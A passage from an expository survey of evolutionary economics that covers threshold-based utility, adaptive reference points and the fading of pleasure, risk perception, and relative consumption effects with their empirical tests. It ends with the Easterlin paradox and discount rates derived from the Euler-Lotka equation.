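The probabilities that a value falls above or below the threshold add up to 1, so the sum of their squares is smallest when they are equal. The best threshold is therefore the median, where the creature errs 25 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent at a threshold that 80 per cent of values fall below.

For example, let the density of values be 2(1 − y), so that poor options are common and values close to 1 are rare. Then F(y) = 1 − (1 − y)², and the median is about 0.29.

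### From thresholds to a utility curve

With N thresholds, the creature sees which of N + 1 intervals each value falls in and errs only when both values share an interval. Its probability of error is half the sum of the squared probabilities of the intervals, which is again smallest when all the intervals are equally probable. The nth threshold therefore belongs where F equals n/(N + 1). Each interval contributes 1/(2(N + 1)²) to the error, and the N + 1 of them add up to

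1/(2(N + 1)).

Nine thresholds should be at the deciles, and the creature then makes mistakes 5 per cent of the time. With 99 thresholds, it makes mistakes 0.5 per cent of the time. Robson assumed that finer perception uses more biological resources, which limits the number of thresholds.

The simplest utility function is the number of thresholds that a value exceeds, divided by N. As the number of thresholds grows, an option's utility approaches F, the share of all options that are worse. In the example, utility is 1 − (1 − y)², which rises by 0.17 as y goes from 0.1 to 0.2 but by only 0.03 as y goes from 0.8 to 0.9.

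Simon Laughlin had argued in 1981 for the same spacing in vision because it lets a signal carry the most information about what the eye sees. The general principle, called efficient coding, is to use limited precision where it is most useful.

The shape of the curve depends on which values the creature usually encounters. If all values are equally common, the curve is a straight line. If large values are the most common, equal gains feel larger as values rise. If middling values are the most common, the curve is S-shaped, steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed an S-shaped curve in 1979 as part of prospect theory, their account of how people choose between gambles.

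### Counting the size of mistakes

Minimising the number of mistakes treats a choice of 0.30 over 0.31 as being just as bad as a choice of 0.1 over 0.9, but selection responds to lost fitness. With one threshold at c, the creature does better than a coin toss by

∫ (y − μ) f(y) dy, taken from c to 1,

where f is the density and μ the mean. This is largest when it includes every value above the mean and none below, so the threshold belongs at the mean, as Robson noted in 2001. In the example, the mean is 1/3. A creature with its threshold there gets 0.4321 on average, against 0.4310 with the threshold at the median, although it makes slightly more mistakes. A creature that always chose correctly would get 0.4667.

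With many thresholds, each should sit at the mean of the values that fall between its two neighbours. Netzer (2009) derived the resulting utility curve in *Evolution of Time Preferences and Attitudes toward Risk*, and we can reconstruct it from a single narrow interval of width w, where values have density f. Both values fall in the interval with probability (fw)². The creature then chooses wrongly half the time, and two values in the interval differ by w/3 on average, so the expected loss is f²w³/6. There are 1/w such intervals per unit of length, so the loss per unit of length is f²w²/6.

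Let h be the density of thresholds. Because w is proportional to 1/h, the total loss is proportional to the integral of f²/h². In the best arrangement, moving a threshold from one place to another gains nothing, so f²/h³ is the same everywhere and h is proportional to f^(2/3). Minimizing the number of mistakes instead means minimizing the integral of f²/h, and the same reasoning then makes h proportional to f, as before.

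Under Netzer's rule, a region where values are one-eighth as common gets a quarter as many thresholds, rather than one-eighth as many. Mistakes in regions where values are uncommon are rare, but they are large because the intervals between thresholds are wide. In the example, utility becomes 1 − (1 − y)^(5/3).

| Gain in value | Rise in utility, fewest mistakes | Rise in utility, least lost fitness |
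|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Equal gains still feel smaller at higher levels, but the effect is weaker. The difference in lost fitness between the two rules is also small. With many thresholds, the rule that minimises mistakes loses about 16 per cent more fitness than Netzer's, but with nine thresholds both losses are below 0.002.

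### How thresholds could find their places

These results describe where thresholds should be for a given distribution. Selection cannot build the right positions into a creature if the distribution changes within its lifetime. Robson, Whitehead and Robalino's 2022 manuscript *Adaptive Cardinal Utility*, published a year later as *Adaptive utility*, proposes a rule by which the thresholds move automatically.

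Whenever a value arrives, the two thresholds on either side of it move one small step towards it. For example, with a step of 0.0005, a value of 0.35 moves thresholds at 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.3005 and 0.3995. The ends of the scale, at 0 and 1, stay fixed. Intervals that receive many values therefore shrink, which widens neighbouring intervals that receive few.

A threshold moves up when a value lands in the interval just above it and down when a value lands in the interval just below. It stops drifting when those two intervals are equally probable. If that holds for every threshold, all the intervals are equally probable, which is the arrangement with the fewest mistakes. Robson and Whitehead's team prove that, as the steps they move in shrink, the thresholds spend almost all their time arbitrarily close to these positions, wherever they started. The creature doesn't need to know the distribution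 and only has to perceive which interval a value falls in.

The thresholds never settle completely, because every new value moves them. A larger step makes them fluctuate more but adapt faster when circumstances change. Robson and colleagues suggest that the best step is small in stable surroundings and large in changing ones. This would fit the observation that people take years to get used to a new region but adjust to the stakes of a card game within an evening.

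For the fitness criterion, Robson and colleagues change the rule so that a threshold moves only with a probability equal to the square root of the width of the interval in which the value landed. Wide intervals then attract thresholds more strongly, and with many thresholds the spacing approaches Netzer's. With few thresholds the match is inexact. In the example, a single threshold settles at about 0.35, but the best place is 1/3. A creature can find a median by counting how many values fall on each side, but to find a mean it must know how far away they are, which the model assumes it cannot perceive. Because the difference in fitness is small, Robson and colleagues think the simpler rule may be the better choice.

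The rule also requires the creature to register the option it rejects as well as the one it chooses. With one threshold, the chosen option falls below the threshold only when both options do, which has probability F², where F is the probability that a single option falls below it. If the creature learned only from what it chose, the threshold would settle where F² is one half. F would then be about 0.71, and the creature would err 29 per cent of the time instead of 25. Most of us remember the meal we ate better than the one we passed over, so real thresholds may be higher than the theoretical optimum.

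### A lasting improvement whose pleasure fades

Robson and colleagues simulated how the simple rule responds when values rise permanently. They used nine thresholds, a step of 0.0005 and 100,000 periods. For the first 20,000 periods, values were spread evenly between 0 and 1. After that, their cumulative distribution F(x) was x⁵, which raised the average value from 0.5 to about 0.83.

After the change, average utility rose sharply, from 0.5 to an expected 0.87 with the thresholds still at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. A value of 0.5, previously average, was now among the lowest the creature met. The thresholds then moved to the new deciles, the lowest of which is 0.63, and average utility fell back to its old level.

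Average utility returns fully to its earlier level because an option's utility is defined as its percentile rank, and percentile ranks average one half whatever the distribution. Rayo and Becker worked out where a reference point should be. Robson and colleagues also model how it gets there, and they predict that the pleasure fades gradually.

Under Netzer's criterion, average utility usually returns only part of the way to its earlier level, and it can also overshoot. Once utility has adapted, its average depends on the shape of the distribution but not on its scale. It settles at 0.45 for the density 2(1 − y) and at 0.55 for the mirror image, in which high values are more common. If a creature moves from the first distribution to the second, but with every value in the second divided by four, the average value it gets falls from 1/3 to 1/6. Its average utility first drops from 0.45 to about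 0.26, then eventually climbs to 0.55. Robson and colleagues conclude that average happiness can move in the opposite direction to a person's circumstances, which adds to the doubts about satisfaction surveys in the previous section.

### The taste for rising income

If rewards keep improving, the thresholds never catch up. Suppose there are three thresholds, and values are spread evenly over a range of fixed width that moves up by one threshold step every twenty periods. To keep pace, each threshold must move up more often than down, so each interval must be 5 percentage points more probable than the one below it. The four intervals then have probabilities of 17.5, 22.5, 27.5 and 32.5 per cent. Average utility stays at 0.58 instead of 0.5 for as long as rewards keep rising. If the range moves down at the same speed, average utility is 0.42.

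In a simulation by Robson and colleagues, rewards rose steadily for 50,000 periods, jumped to a much higher level and then fell at the same rate. Average utility spiked briefly after the jump but was otherwise lower while rewards were falling than while they were rising, even though the rewards themselves were higher. Robson and Robalino connect this to the Easterlin paradox, since steady growth raises happiness to a higher level but does not keep raising it.

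They also use it to explain why wages rise with years of service. The standard explanation is that firms train workers early and pay them more later so that they stay. Robert Frank and Robert Hutchens pointed out in 1993 that this doesn't fit airline pilots or intercity bus drivers well. Pilots in the United States mostly learned to fly in the military, and bus drivers have little room to improve over a long career, yet both earn more with tenure. Frank and Hutchens concluded that workers must simply like rising pay.

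A person needs some foresight to act on this taste. Robson and Robalino assume that she correctly anticipates how her utility will adapt and chooses the income path with the highest average utility. But the forager in Robson and Samuelson's model did well because she did not foresee how she would adapt. Both assumptions can hold only if people foresee adapting to a gradual rise but not to a single large change, and neither model gives a reason for that difference. A different theory is that a worker might choose rising pay because she has enjoyed raises before, without making any forecast.

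Evidence that recent experience affects how a reward is valued doesn't depend on foresight. In a 1949 experiment that Robson describes, David Zeaman trained rats to run for a small reward and then switched them to a large one. They ran faster than if they had always received the large reward, and rats switched from large to small ran more slowly than if they had always received the small one. Martin Vestergaard and Wolfram Schultz reported in 2015 that people systematically preferred options whose payments had grown over options that paid more in total but declined. Robson and colleagues acknowledge that a weak memory for early payments would also produce this preference.

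### Why a curved scale need not distort gambles

So far each option has had a certain outcome. The creature prefers 0.7 to 0.6 under any rising utility curve, so the curvature affects only how often it errs. Economists care about curvature mostly because it affects choices involving gambles. Someone who maximises the expected value of 1 − (1 − y)² will take a certain 0.42 over an even chance of 0.2 or 0.8, which averages 0.5. Since y already measures fitness, that choice is a mistake when each individual's luck is independent of everyone else's. Robson (2001) and Netzer (2009) both derived their curves from choices between certain outcomes, but hoped to explain behaviour towards gambles.

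In *Risk Perception*, Netzer, Robson and colleagues (2024) ask when the mistake would occur. In their model, a person collects many impressions of what a gamble pays in each possible state of the world. Each impression passes through a curved scale m and picks up some noise. She then has to estimate the gamble's average payoff from these impressions.

Suppose she knows that the two states have different payoffs. She averages her impressions of each state separately, inverts the scale to turn each average back into an amount, and weights the two amounts by their probabilities. With enough impressions the noise averages out, so she gets 0.2 and 0.8, and their weighted average is 0.5. Inverting the scale removes the curve's effect on her choice.

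Suppose she treats the gamble as though it paid one fixed amount and attributes all the variation in her impressions to noise. She first averages m(0.2) = 0.36 and m(0.8) = 0.96 to get 0.66, then inverts m to get an estimate of 0.42. She behaves exactly like someone with the utility function m, although she has no dislike of risk. Her estimate also depends on how often she thought about each outcome. If she pictured the bad one twice as often as the good one, her estimate would be 0.34, whatever the true odds.

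Most real cases fall in between, as Netzer and colleagues illustrate with baggage insurance. A traveller may separate "damage" from "no damage" but lump all kinds of damage together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she is left with 1 if nothing happens, 0.6 after minor damage and 0.2 if the bag is lost, and that each mishap has a probability of 5 per cent. Insurance is worth 0.060 to her. If she averages her impressions of the two mishaps on the scale m, she will pay up to 0.063. If an advertisement makes her picture a lost bag three times as often as minor damage, she will pay up to 0.072. Most of this overpayment comes from what she pictures rather than from the curve. If a lost bag were the only possible mishap, neither would make her overpay.

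The model predicts that people become less averse to risk as they learn to tell the relevant states apart, and Netzer and colleagues cite several experiments in which experience moved people towards risk neutrality. In a second version, the person starts out expecting little risk and revises that expectation as impressions come in. Her aversion to a small gamble is then the ordinary amount for the curve m, multiplied by

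(1 + 4z)/(1 + z)²,

where z increases with the number of impressions and with the amount of risk she expected. When z is very large, the factor is close to zero and she ignores risk. On the way there, however, it first rises to 4/3 at z = 0.5 and drops below 1 only when z passes 2. More time to think should therefore make some people slightly more cautious before it makes them less so. This may be one reason why experiments on time pressure disagree. Michael Kirchler and colleagues found in 2017 that pressure made people more averse to risk over gains and keener on it over losses, whereas Martin Kocher, Julius Pahlke and Stefan Trautmann had not found more risk aversion under pressure in 2013.

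Netzer and colleagues also ask which scale and habits of attention would serve a person who understands the gambles she faces. Precision matters most when a gamble and its sure alternative are nearly equal in value. An extreme payoff in a likely state usually makes the choice obvious, so when the choice is close, extreme payoffs tend to occur in unlikely states. An S-shaped scale is least precise at the extremes, and the person compensates by thinking about unlikely states more often than their probability warrants. If she keeps these habits when she faces gambles she doesn't fully understand, she will overweight small probabilities, as in prospect theory. Herold and Netzer (2012) had similarly concluded that distorting probabilities can partly correct for an S-shaped value function.

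A person with the right model can undo the curve only when she has many impressions. Mel Win Khaw, Ziang Li and Michael Woodford argued in 2021 that when perception is very noisy, a sensible person should adjust her estimate of an unusually large payoff towards what she expected. She then undervalues the prize in a gamble and looks averse to risk even at small stakes, without treating different states as the same. In their experiment, people chose repeatedly between a sure sum and a fixed chance of a larger one. The same person often gave different answers to the same question, which fits noisy perception better than a fixed utility function.

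### Experiments on adapting scales

In *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, Stauffer, Lak and Schultz found that monkeys had S-shaped utility curves. These curves also predicted the monkeys' choices between gambles that the researchers had not used to construct them. The dopamine neurons' response to the juice itself followed the slope of the curve, so the same extra amount produced a larger response where the curve was steep.

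The threshold model predicts an S-shaped curve if middling amounts of juice were the most common, but the experiment cannot establish that this is why the curves had that shape. Testing this would require changing the mix of rewards and seeing whether the curve moves. The result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that curvature reflects a misunderstanding of gambles, because the monkeys needed a huge number of trials to learn what the gambles involved and still did not value them at their average payout. Perhaps a second squirt of juice is worth less to a monkey than the first.

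In experiments published in 2022, Cary Frydman and Lawrence Jin had people choose between gambles and sure sums, and varied which amounts came up often. Subjects' choices responded more sharply to differences between amounts they saw frequently. In a separate task, they judged which of two numbers was larger, and were faster and more accurate with numbers they had seen more often. Efficient coding predicts these results, including the pattern of mistakes. The effect appeared within a single experiment, too quickly for the subjects' needs or wealth to have changed.

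The second task matches the threshold model more closely because it involves no risk, but it also shows that the idea extends beyond reward. If frequent exposure sharpens the perception of printed numbers, a general property of perception may explain the results. The experiments would then give no particular support to the claim that selection shaped a scale of value for choosing food. The two explanations don't conflict, since Robson's argument requires only that such a scale helps.

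### How much of risk aversion is arithmetic

In 2024, Ryan Oprea published a more radical challenge, comparing how people value gambles with how they value "deterministic mirrors". A mirror pays the average of a gamble for certain, but its description splits the payment into the same parts. If the gamble is an even chance of 20 dollars or nothing, its mirror might pay half of 20 dollars plus half of nothing. The mirror has no risk, so a person who can add up the parts should value it at 10 dollars, and should value the gamble at less if they fear risk.

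Subjects valued gambles and mirrors in essentially the same way. They undervalued and overvalued the mirrors in the same cases where prospect theory predicts that people undervalue and overvalue gambles, even though the mirrors had no probabilities to distort. Much of what looks like an attitude to risk therefore seems to come from the difficulty of combining several amounts into one.

Netzer and colleagues count Oprea's result in favour of their model, and it fits well. In their account, people make mistakes when they average impressions on a curved scale, and the same averaging would mislead them when no chance is involved. The result is harder to reconcile with the idea that the curves measured in laboratories are fixed tastes that evolved for risk. The relation between food and offspring can still be concave, since a hungry animal facing a bad winter has stakes that no laboratory offers.

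The finding has limits. Subjects who mistook the mirrors for gambles would also have treated the two alike, so the result depends heavily on how well they understood their instructions. An explanation based on difficulty with arithmetic also predicts less than the threshold model does. People who find a sum hard might settle on a figure somewhere in the middle, whatever rewards they had recently received. If valuations of mirrors shifted with the range of recent payments, as choices did in Frydman and Jin's experiments, that would favour an adapting scale over difficulty with arithmetic.

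Complexity doesn't explain the extra caution in the laser experiment, however, because sharing the laser with others did not make the sums any harder.

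## Caring about what others have

The creatures in the last two sections judge a reward mostly by their own past rewards. People also judge what they have by what their neighbours and colleagues have, which economists call a relative consumption effect. Evolutionary explanations of this effect are based either on the information that other people's consumption carries or on competition for mates and resources, which only some people can win.

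### What a neighbour's dinner reveals

*Information-Based Relative Consumption Effects* (Samuelson, 2004) develops the first explanation. A forager cannot directly observe how rich her surroundings are, but she can see how much others eat, and they have evidence that she lacks. If she drew the right conclusion from their consumption, she would not need to care about it for its own sake. In Samuelson's model, she misjudges how reliable her own evidence is compared with theirs, and selection compensates by making her utility depend on their consumption.

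Suppose, with invented numbers, that good and bad seasons are equally common. A forager should eat 1 unit a day in a bad season, to make her stores last, and 2 in a good one. She loses fitness equal to the square of the difference between what she eats and the right amount, so the best amount to eat each day is 1 unit plus the probability, given what she knows, that the season is good. Her own evidence points to the right season 75 per cent of the time. Her neighbour has separate, equally reliable evidence, and what he eats shows which season it points to.

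If her evidence and her neighbour's both point to a good season, the probability of one is 90 per cent and she should eat 1.9. If they disagree, they cancel out and she should eat 1.5. But suppose she believes her own evidence is right 90 per cent of the time. When it points to a good season and her neighbour eats little, she puts the probability of a good season at 75 per cent and eats 1.75.

Selection can correct this by making her dislike eating more or less than he does. Her utility is then her fitness minus 0.625 times the square of the gap between their meals. He also overrates his own evidence, so he eats 1.9 or 1.1.

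| Her evidence | Neighbour eats | Best meal | Meal without the taste | Meal with the taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good season | 1.9 | 1.90 | 1.96 | 1.94 |
| Good season | 1.1 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.50 |
| Bad season | 1.9 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| Bad season | 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.06 |

The taste removes about 96 per cent of the fitness loss from her misjudging the evidence. It helps only while her neighbour's meals are informative. If he eats well because he has inherited a full storehouse, she can learn nothing about the season from his meals, and the taste roughly doubles her loss, from 0.023 to 0.049.

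We cannot tell from her choices whether his feast makes her miserable, because we could add to her utility any amount that depends only on what he eats and she would still choose the same meals. Samuelson's argument therefore explains why people copy their neighbours better than it explains why they resent them. Nöldeke and Samuelson (2005) published a correction to the original paper under the same title, *Information-Based Relative Consumption Effects*, and anyone relying on the original's formal results should read both.

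### Copying a neighbour who shares the same instincts

Rayo and Robson reach a similar result without assuming any misjudgement. As in their model of appetite, each individual has inherited tastes that reflect ancestral information, plus her own local signal. Here, two individuals in the same surroundings choose one after the other, and the second sees the first's choice but not the signal that led to it.

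Let a be the precision of the ancestral information (one divided by the variance of its noise) and b the precision of each individual's local signal. In their example, where noise is normal and the best action equals the unknown state, the first individual's action is already the best mixture of ancestral information and his own signal. The second individual should choose

x₂ = [(a + b)x₁ + b t₂] / (a + 2b),

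where x₁ is the first individual's action and t₂ is her own signal. Selection can produce this choice by subtracting (1 + a/b)(x₂ − x₁)² from her fitness. She ends up "keeping up with the Joneses", though her action rises by less than his does.

The weight on the neighbour's action is one half if the ancestral information is worthless, two-thirds if it is as precise as a local signal, and ten-elevenths if it is nine times as precise. The weight rises even though the second individual has the same ancestral information built into her own tastes. The neighbour's action already combines that information with his local signal, so she gets both by giving his action a large weight.

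Rayo and Robson connect this to experiments on rhesus monkeys that Michael Cook and Susan Mineka published in 1989. The monkeys had no inborn fear of snakes but readily learned it by watching another monkey act afraid. Teaching them to fear flowers this way was much harder. That difference fits the model, because the weight in the formula rises with the precision of ancestral information, which is presumably higher for snakes. The lack of an inborn fear does not fit, because the first individual in the model also acts on ancestral information, so a monkey that has never seen another monkey frightened should already be wary.

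### Neighbours as a benchmark for happiness

In Rayo and Becker's model, a forager and her neighbours share some of their luck, such as a drought, so her best reference point is their average haul. A firm judges a salesman against his colleagues for the same reason. Unlike the two models above, this one implies that richer neighbours make her less happy.

It also implies that she gets used to them. When her own luck lasts, the best reference point is her last haul plus the change in her peers' average. Suppose she and her peers all bring home 10 units, and then their average rises permanently to 13 while her haul stays at 10. In the first year her reference point is 13, so she is unhappy. In the second year her peers' average no longer changes, so her reference point returns to 10 and her chance of being happy is even again. If only half of her luck carried over from year to year, her reference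 point would settle at 11.5 and her peers' higher average would keep bothering her. So when luck lasts, someone who has always been richer should bother her less than someone who has just overtaken her.

### Rank as a prize

If the richest men marry the richest women, wealth is worth having for the rank it gives, regardless of what it reveals about the season. In a 1992 model by Harold Cole, George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite, families save more than they otherwise would because wealth improves their position in the marriage market. *Incorporating Concern for Relative Wealth into Economic Models* (Cole, Mailath and Postlewaite, 1995) treats the concern for rank as instrumental, meaning that people want rank only for the ordinary goods it brings them.

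A person who understood the marriage market could want rank solely because it improves their marriage prospects, with no inherited taste for it. Selection could favor such a taste if our ancestors understood courtship poorly, and Samuelson and Swinkels make a similar argument about appetite and sex.

Collins's *An evolutionary explanation of consumption* summarises a model by Giulio De Fraja based on mate choice. Men divide their resources between conspicuous consumption and activities that help them survive, but women see only the consumption. Men of higher quality have more resources to divide, so conspicuous consumption can be evidence of quality even though it uses resources that could have helped the man survive.

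A taste for rank could also explain a puzzle about gambling. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage observed in 1948 that people refuse bets with moderate gains and losses but buy lottery tickets. They proposed a utility curve that flattens at first and then steepens. But if the curve depended on wealth alone, economic growth would move people past the steep part, and lotteries would need smaller prizes to attract them. Robson and Robalino report that the prizes have grown instead. Robson argued in 1992 that concern for one's place in the wealth distribution would account for both facts.

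For example, suppose that a person has wealth of 20, and her utility is the natural logarithm of her wealth plus twice the share of people poorer than she is. Five per cent of people are spread evenly between 0 and 40, 90 per cent between 40 and 60, and the rest are richer. She refuses an even chance of winning or losing 1, because losing would lower her utility slightly more than winning would raise it. But she will pay 1 for a ticket with a 1 in 32 chance of paying 30, although it returns only 94 per cent of its price on average. Winning would lift her past 43 per cent of the population, while losing would barely lower her rank. If she did not care about rank, she would refuse the ticket. If everyone's wealth doubles, she will still buy the ticket when its price and prize double too.

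A third possibility is that rank settles disputes. *Evolution of Risk-Taking Behaviour and Status Preferences in Anti-Coordination Games* (2020) models situations in which individuals do best by acting differently from one another, as when two animals meet over a carcass and one should give way. If both can see who has consumed more, they can use that to decide who yields. Individuals who start out identical then take gambles that create differences in rank, even though each would otherwise prefer a safe meal. The resulting hierarchy raises the group's fitness because fewer encounters go badly.

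### Telling inference from rivalry

Both explanations predict that people will spend more when their neighbours do. In *Recent Developments in Evolution and Economics*, a conference talk from the same year as his model, Samuelson (2004) said that an evolutionary explanation is useful only if it adds something to the bare claim that people have a taste for a thing. He said it was "not yet clear" that such explanations do.

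One useful test is to compare how someone responds to neighbours who compete with her and to neighbours who don't. A retired neighbour's spending may reveal as much about local conditions as that of a neighbour her own age, but he doesn't compete with her for a job or a spouse. If inference explains the effect, she should respond to both neighbours, whereas if rivalry explains it, she should respond mainly to the one her own age. Another test is whether it matters how far ahead a neighbour is. It should under inference, because a bigger meal is stronger evidence of a good season, but under pure rivalry for rank only the order matters.

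Hidden wealth also helps distinguish between models of overconsumption. *Visibility Bias in the Transmission of Consumption Beliefs and Undersaving* (Han, Hirshleifer and Walden, 2019) models people who notice others' spending more than their saving, conclude that the future looks good, and spend more themselves. When nobody can tell who is rich, a neighbour's new car may reflect his fortune rather than his expectations, so it is weaker evidence about the future. Hidden wealth therefore reduces overconsumption in this model, whereas in models where people spend to signal their wealth, it gives them the reason to spend. Han and colleagues also infer that telling people how much others really save would help them save more.

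Laboratory experiments can remove the information that other people's consumption provides. *The Joneses Visit an Economics Lab* (2026) compares models based on rank, on the average, and on separate feelings of envy and pride. Players' conspicuous spending depended little on what they had earned. Removing the information cannot rule out Samuelson's account, though, because a taste that evolved to correct inferences would still operate when there was nothing to infer.

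### Neighbours, colleagues and tax records

In 2005, Erzo Luttmer tested whether people are less happy when their neighbours earn more, using a survey of about 10,000 Americans interviewed in the late 1980s and again in the early 1990s. He estimated average earnings in each person's local area, which had at least 100,000 people, from the area's mix of industries and occupations. This reduces the risk that some local event had raised both earnings and happiness. Among people with the same income, those with higher-earning neighbours were less happy. A rise in neighbours' earnings lowered happiness about as much as an equal fall in a person's own income, and the effect was stronger among people who socialised more with their neighbours.

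Unhappy people might for some reason choose to live in rich areas. Luttmer followed individuals over time, which makes this less likely to explain the link between having richer neighbours and being less happy. But his design does not show whether people mind their neighbours' money or something that comes with it, such as higher local prices.

In an experiment published in 2012, David Card, Alexandre Mas, Enrico Moretti and Emmanuel Saez told a random selection of staff at three University of California campuses about a newspaper's website that listed the salaries of state employees. A few days later they surveyed all the staff and received more than 6,000 replies. Learning about the website made staff who earned less than the median for their department and type of job less satisfied with their pay and more likely to say they would look for another job. It did not make those above the median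 more satisfied. A person's rank among colleagues mattered more than the size of the pay gap.

The importance of rank supports the rivalry explanation over the inference explanation. The lack of any benefit to those above the median is hard to reconcile with Rayo and Becker's model, in which someone who learns that she has beaten the benchmark should feel better, though she may already have believed she was ahead. The study also can't show whether the disappointment lasted, and a worker who finds that she is underpaid has a practical reason to look for another job even if she doesn't care about rank.

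Ricardo Perez-Truglia's 2020 study used surveys from 1985 to 2013 to compare the happiness of richer and poorer Norwegians before and after newspapers put tax records online in 2001. The records had long been public, but once they were online, anyone could look up a neighbour's income in seconds. The gap in happiness grew by 29 per cent and the gap in life satisfaction by 21 per cent. The happiness gap grew more among people with better internet access, and he found no similar change in Germany, where tax records stayed private.

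The website changed nobody's income, so the result points to comparison rather than to anything money buys. The result is harder to explain if people treat others' success as good news about their own prospects, because poorer Norwegians who learned that their compatriots earned more than they had thought should then have become happier. Later research by Zoë Cullen and Perez-Truglia suggests that both reactions occur. Employees of a large bank worked harder after learning that their managers earned more than they had believed, but less hard after learning the same about their peers. An employee might eventually earn a manager's salary herself, whereas a peer's salary mostly shows how her current pay compares.

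### Whether growth makes countries happier

Richard Easterlin pointed out in 1974 that economic growth has little effect on average happiness, even though richer people report being happier than poorer people in the same country. This is known as the Easterlin paradox. It is easy to explain if happiness depends on relative income. A raise then makes one person happier by moving her past others, but giving everyone the same raise leaves their ranking, and so their average happiness, unchanged. James Duesenberry had noticed a similar pattern in spending in 1949. A household a fifth of the way up the income distribution spent about the same share of its income as a household in that position twenty years earlier, rather than the share spent by a household with the same real income back then.

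Combining habit with comparison to peers can produce an implausible prediction. If a person's reference point rose one-for-one with both her own past income and her peers' current income, a general rise in income would eventually make everyone less happy. Rayo and Becker avoid this because their forager also gets used to her peers' success, so her peers' past income lowers her reference point.

Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers argued in 2008 that there was no paradox. They found that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income at about the same rate between countries as within them, and they saw signs of a similar rate over time. Japan had been a leading example of growth without rising happiness, but the wording of its survey had changed over the years. After adjusting for this, they found that satisfaction had risen during the country's rapid growth. They accepted that Americans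 had not become happier.

Easterlin replied that his critics confuse short-run movements with long-run trends. Happiness falls in recessions and recovers afterwards, so it moves with income in the short run but not over longer periods. Easterlin and Kelsey O'Connor restated this position in 2022.

The two sides can disagree for so long partly because the effects are small. At Stevenson and Wolfers's rate of about 0.35 standard deviations of satisfaction per unit of log income, a country whose income grows by 2 per cent a year should gain only about 0.07 standard deviations in a decade. A change in the wording or order of survey questions could easily hide a gain that small, so failing to find a trend doesn't show that it is zero. Robson and Robalino, in their June 2025 survey, state the paradox cautiously, writing that there is less evidence that satisfaction rises over time than that it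 differs between rich and poor.

In a newer objection, *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik argue that people reinterpret the scale as their circumstances change, so a 7 today describes a better life than a 7 did in the 1950s. They estimate the shift by comparing how people rate their past lives with the ratings people gave at the time. After this correction, Americans' well-being rises substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s. The correction depends on people remembering their past accurately, and those who believe in progress may remember it as worse than it was.

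If Prati and Senik are right, some of the apparent effect of richer neighbours could also come from people changing how they use the happiness scale rather than feeling worse. Luttmer thought this unlikely because other measures of well-being and behaviour showed the same pattern. In the California experiment, staff below the median also reported being more likely to look for another job, which does not depend on how they read a happiness scale.

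## Impatience: discount rates derived from births and deaths

Appetite and envy make a creature want things other than descendants, but even a creature that cared only about descendants would be impatient. It would prefer to have a child this year rather than next, because it might die before next year and because a child born sooner can start its own family sooner.

Economists measure impatience by the pure rate of time preference, the yearly rate at which a person discounts future utility only because it comes later. Small differences in this rate have large effects over long periods. At 2 per cent a year, a benefit fifty years away counts for 37 per cent of the same benefit today, but at 5.5 per cent it counts for only 6 per cent. Robson and Robalino point out that global warming looks manageable at the moderate rates William Nordhaus uses in his analysis, but dire at the near-zero rate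 Nicholas Stern prefers. Stern defends his rate on philosophical grounds, so evidence about how impatient people are doesn't refute his view.

### Births at three ages

Suppose that adults live for at most three periods. An adult of age i has xᵢ expected offspring and survives to the next age with probability Sᵢ, and a newborn survives to age one with probability S₀. All this luck strikes individuals independently. Let N₁(t) be the number of people of age one in period t. Those of age two are last period's survivors from age one, and those of age three are the survivors from the period before that. Next period's one-year-olds are the surviving children of all three groups:

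N₁(t + 1) = S₀x₁N₁(t) + S₀S₁x₂N₁(t − 1) + S₀S₁S₂x₃N₁(t − 2).

If the type grows by a steady factor λ, then N₁(t) is N₁(t + 1)/λ, N₁(t − 1) is N₁(t + 1)/λ², and so on. Dividing through by N₁(t + 1) gives the Euler-Lotka equation:

1 = S₀x₁/λ + S₀S₁x₂/λ² + S₀S₁S₂x₃/λ³.

Every term on the right shrinks as λ rises, so only one positive λ solves the equation. Under mild conditions, a population's growth factor converges to this λ whatever its initial mix of ages.

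If a woman has one fewer child at age one, the right-hand side falls by S₀/λ. Each extra child at age two raises it by S₀S₁/λ², so she needs λ/S₁ extra children at that age to leave λ unchanged. In logarithms, the discount rate is ln λ − ln S₁, the population growth rate plus the death rate.

For example, suppose half of newborns survive to age one and 80 per cent of adults survive from each age to the next. If a type has 0.4, 1.2 and 1 offspring at ages one, two and three, multiplying births by survival to each age gives 0.2, 0.48 and 0.32. These sum to one, so the type's numbers stay constant. It could double its births at age one to 0.8 and cut those at age two to 0.7 without changing its growth rate, because each birth at age one is worth 1.25 at age two. A type that instead swapped births at age two for births at age one, one for one, would have 0.8 at both ages and would grow by about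 2 per cent a period. Selection therefore favours impatience, even without mistakes or missing information.

In 1930, the economist Irving Fisher and the biologist Ronald Fisher, who were unrelated, each described one part of this rate. Irving Fisher argued that people discount future rewards partly because they may die before receiving them. *Fisher on the evolution of time preference* (Collins 2013) quotes Ronald Fisher, who likened a growing population to capital at compound interest and the birth of a child to the loan of a life. The child's own offspring repay the loan, and λ is the interest factor at which the discounted repayments equal the loan, which is the 1 on the left-hand side of the equation. Later repayments count for less because the population has grown by then, so each child is a smaller share of it.

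People choose what to eat more often than whether to have a child, so Robson and Robalino let the births at each age depend on consumption at that age. A lifetime plan's growth factor is the one at which its expected births, discounted by that factor for each year of age, add up to 1. Let λ* be the growth factor of the best plan. Any worse plan has a lower growth factor, so its births discounted at λ* add up to less than 1. A person who wants the largest sum at λ* therefore chooses the plan that selection favors. Economists had long assumed nearly the same formula, in which people discount the utility of each date for delay and add up the results. The derivation is harder if eating well at one age also raises fertility at later ages.

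### Relatedness and the interest rate

Evolutionary economists started from a different model. In *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, Hansson and Stuart (1990) modelled selection in an environment that can support only a limited number of people. The types that survive act as though they gave each future generation's well-being per head the same weight as their own. They follow the golden rule of saving, which gives every generation the highest sustainable consumption. Collins objects in *Natural selection and saving* that rich Western countries save far less than this, while Asian countries come closer.

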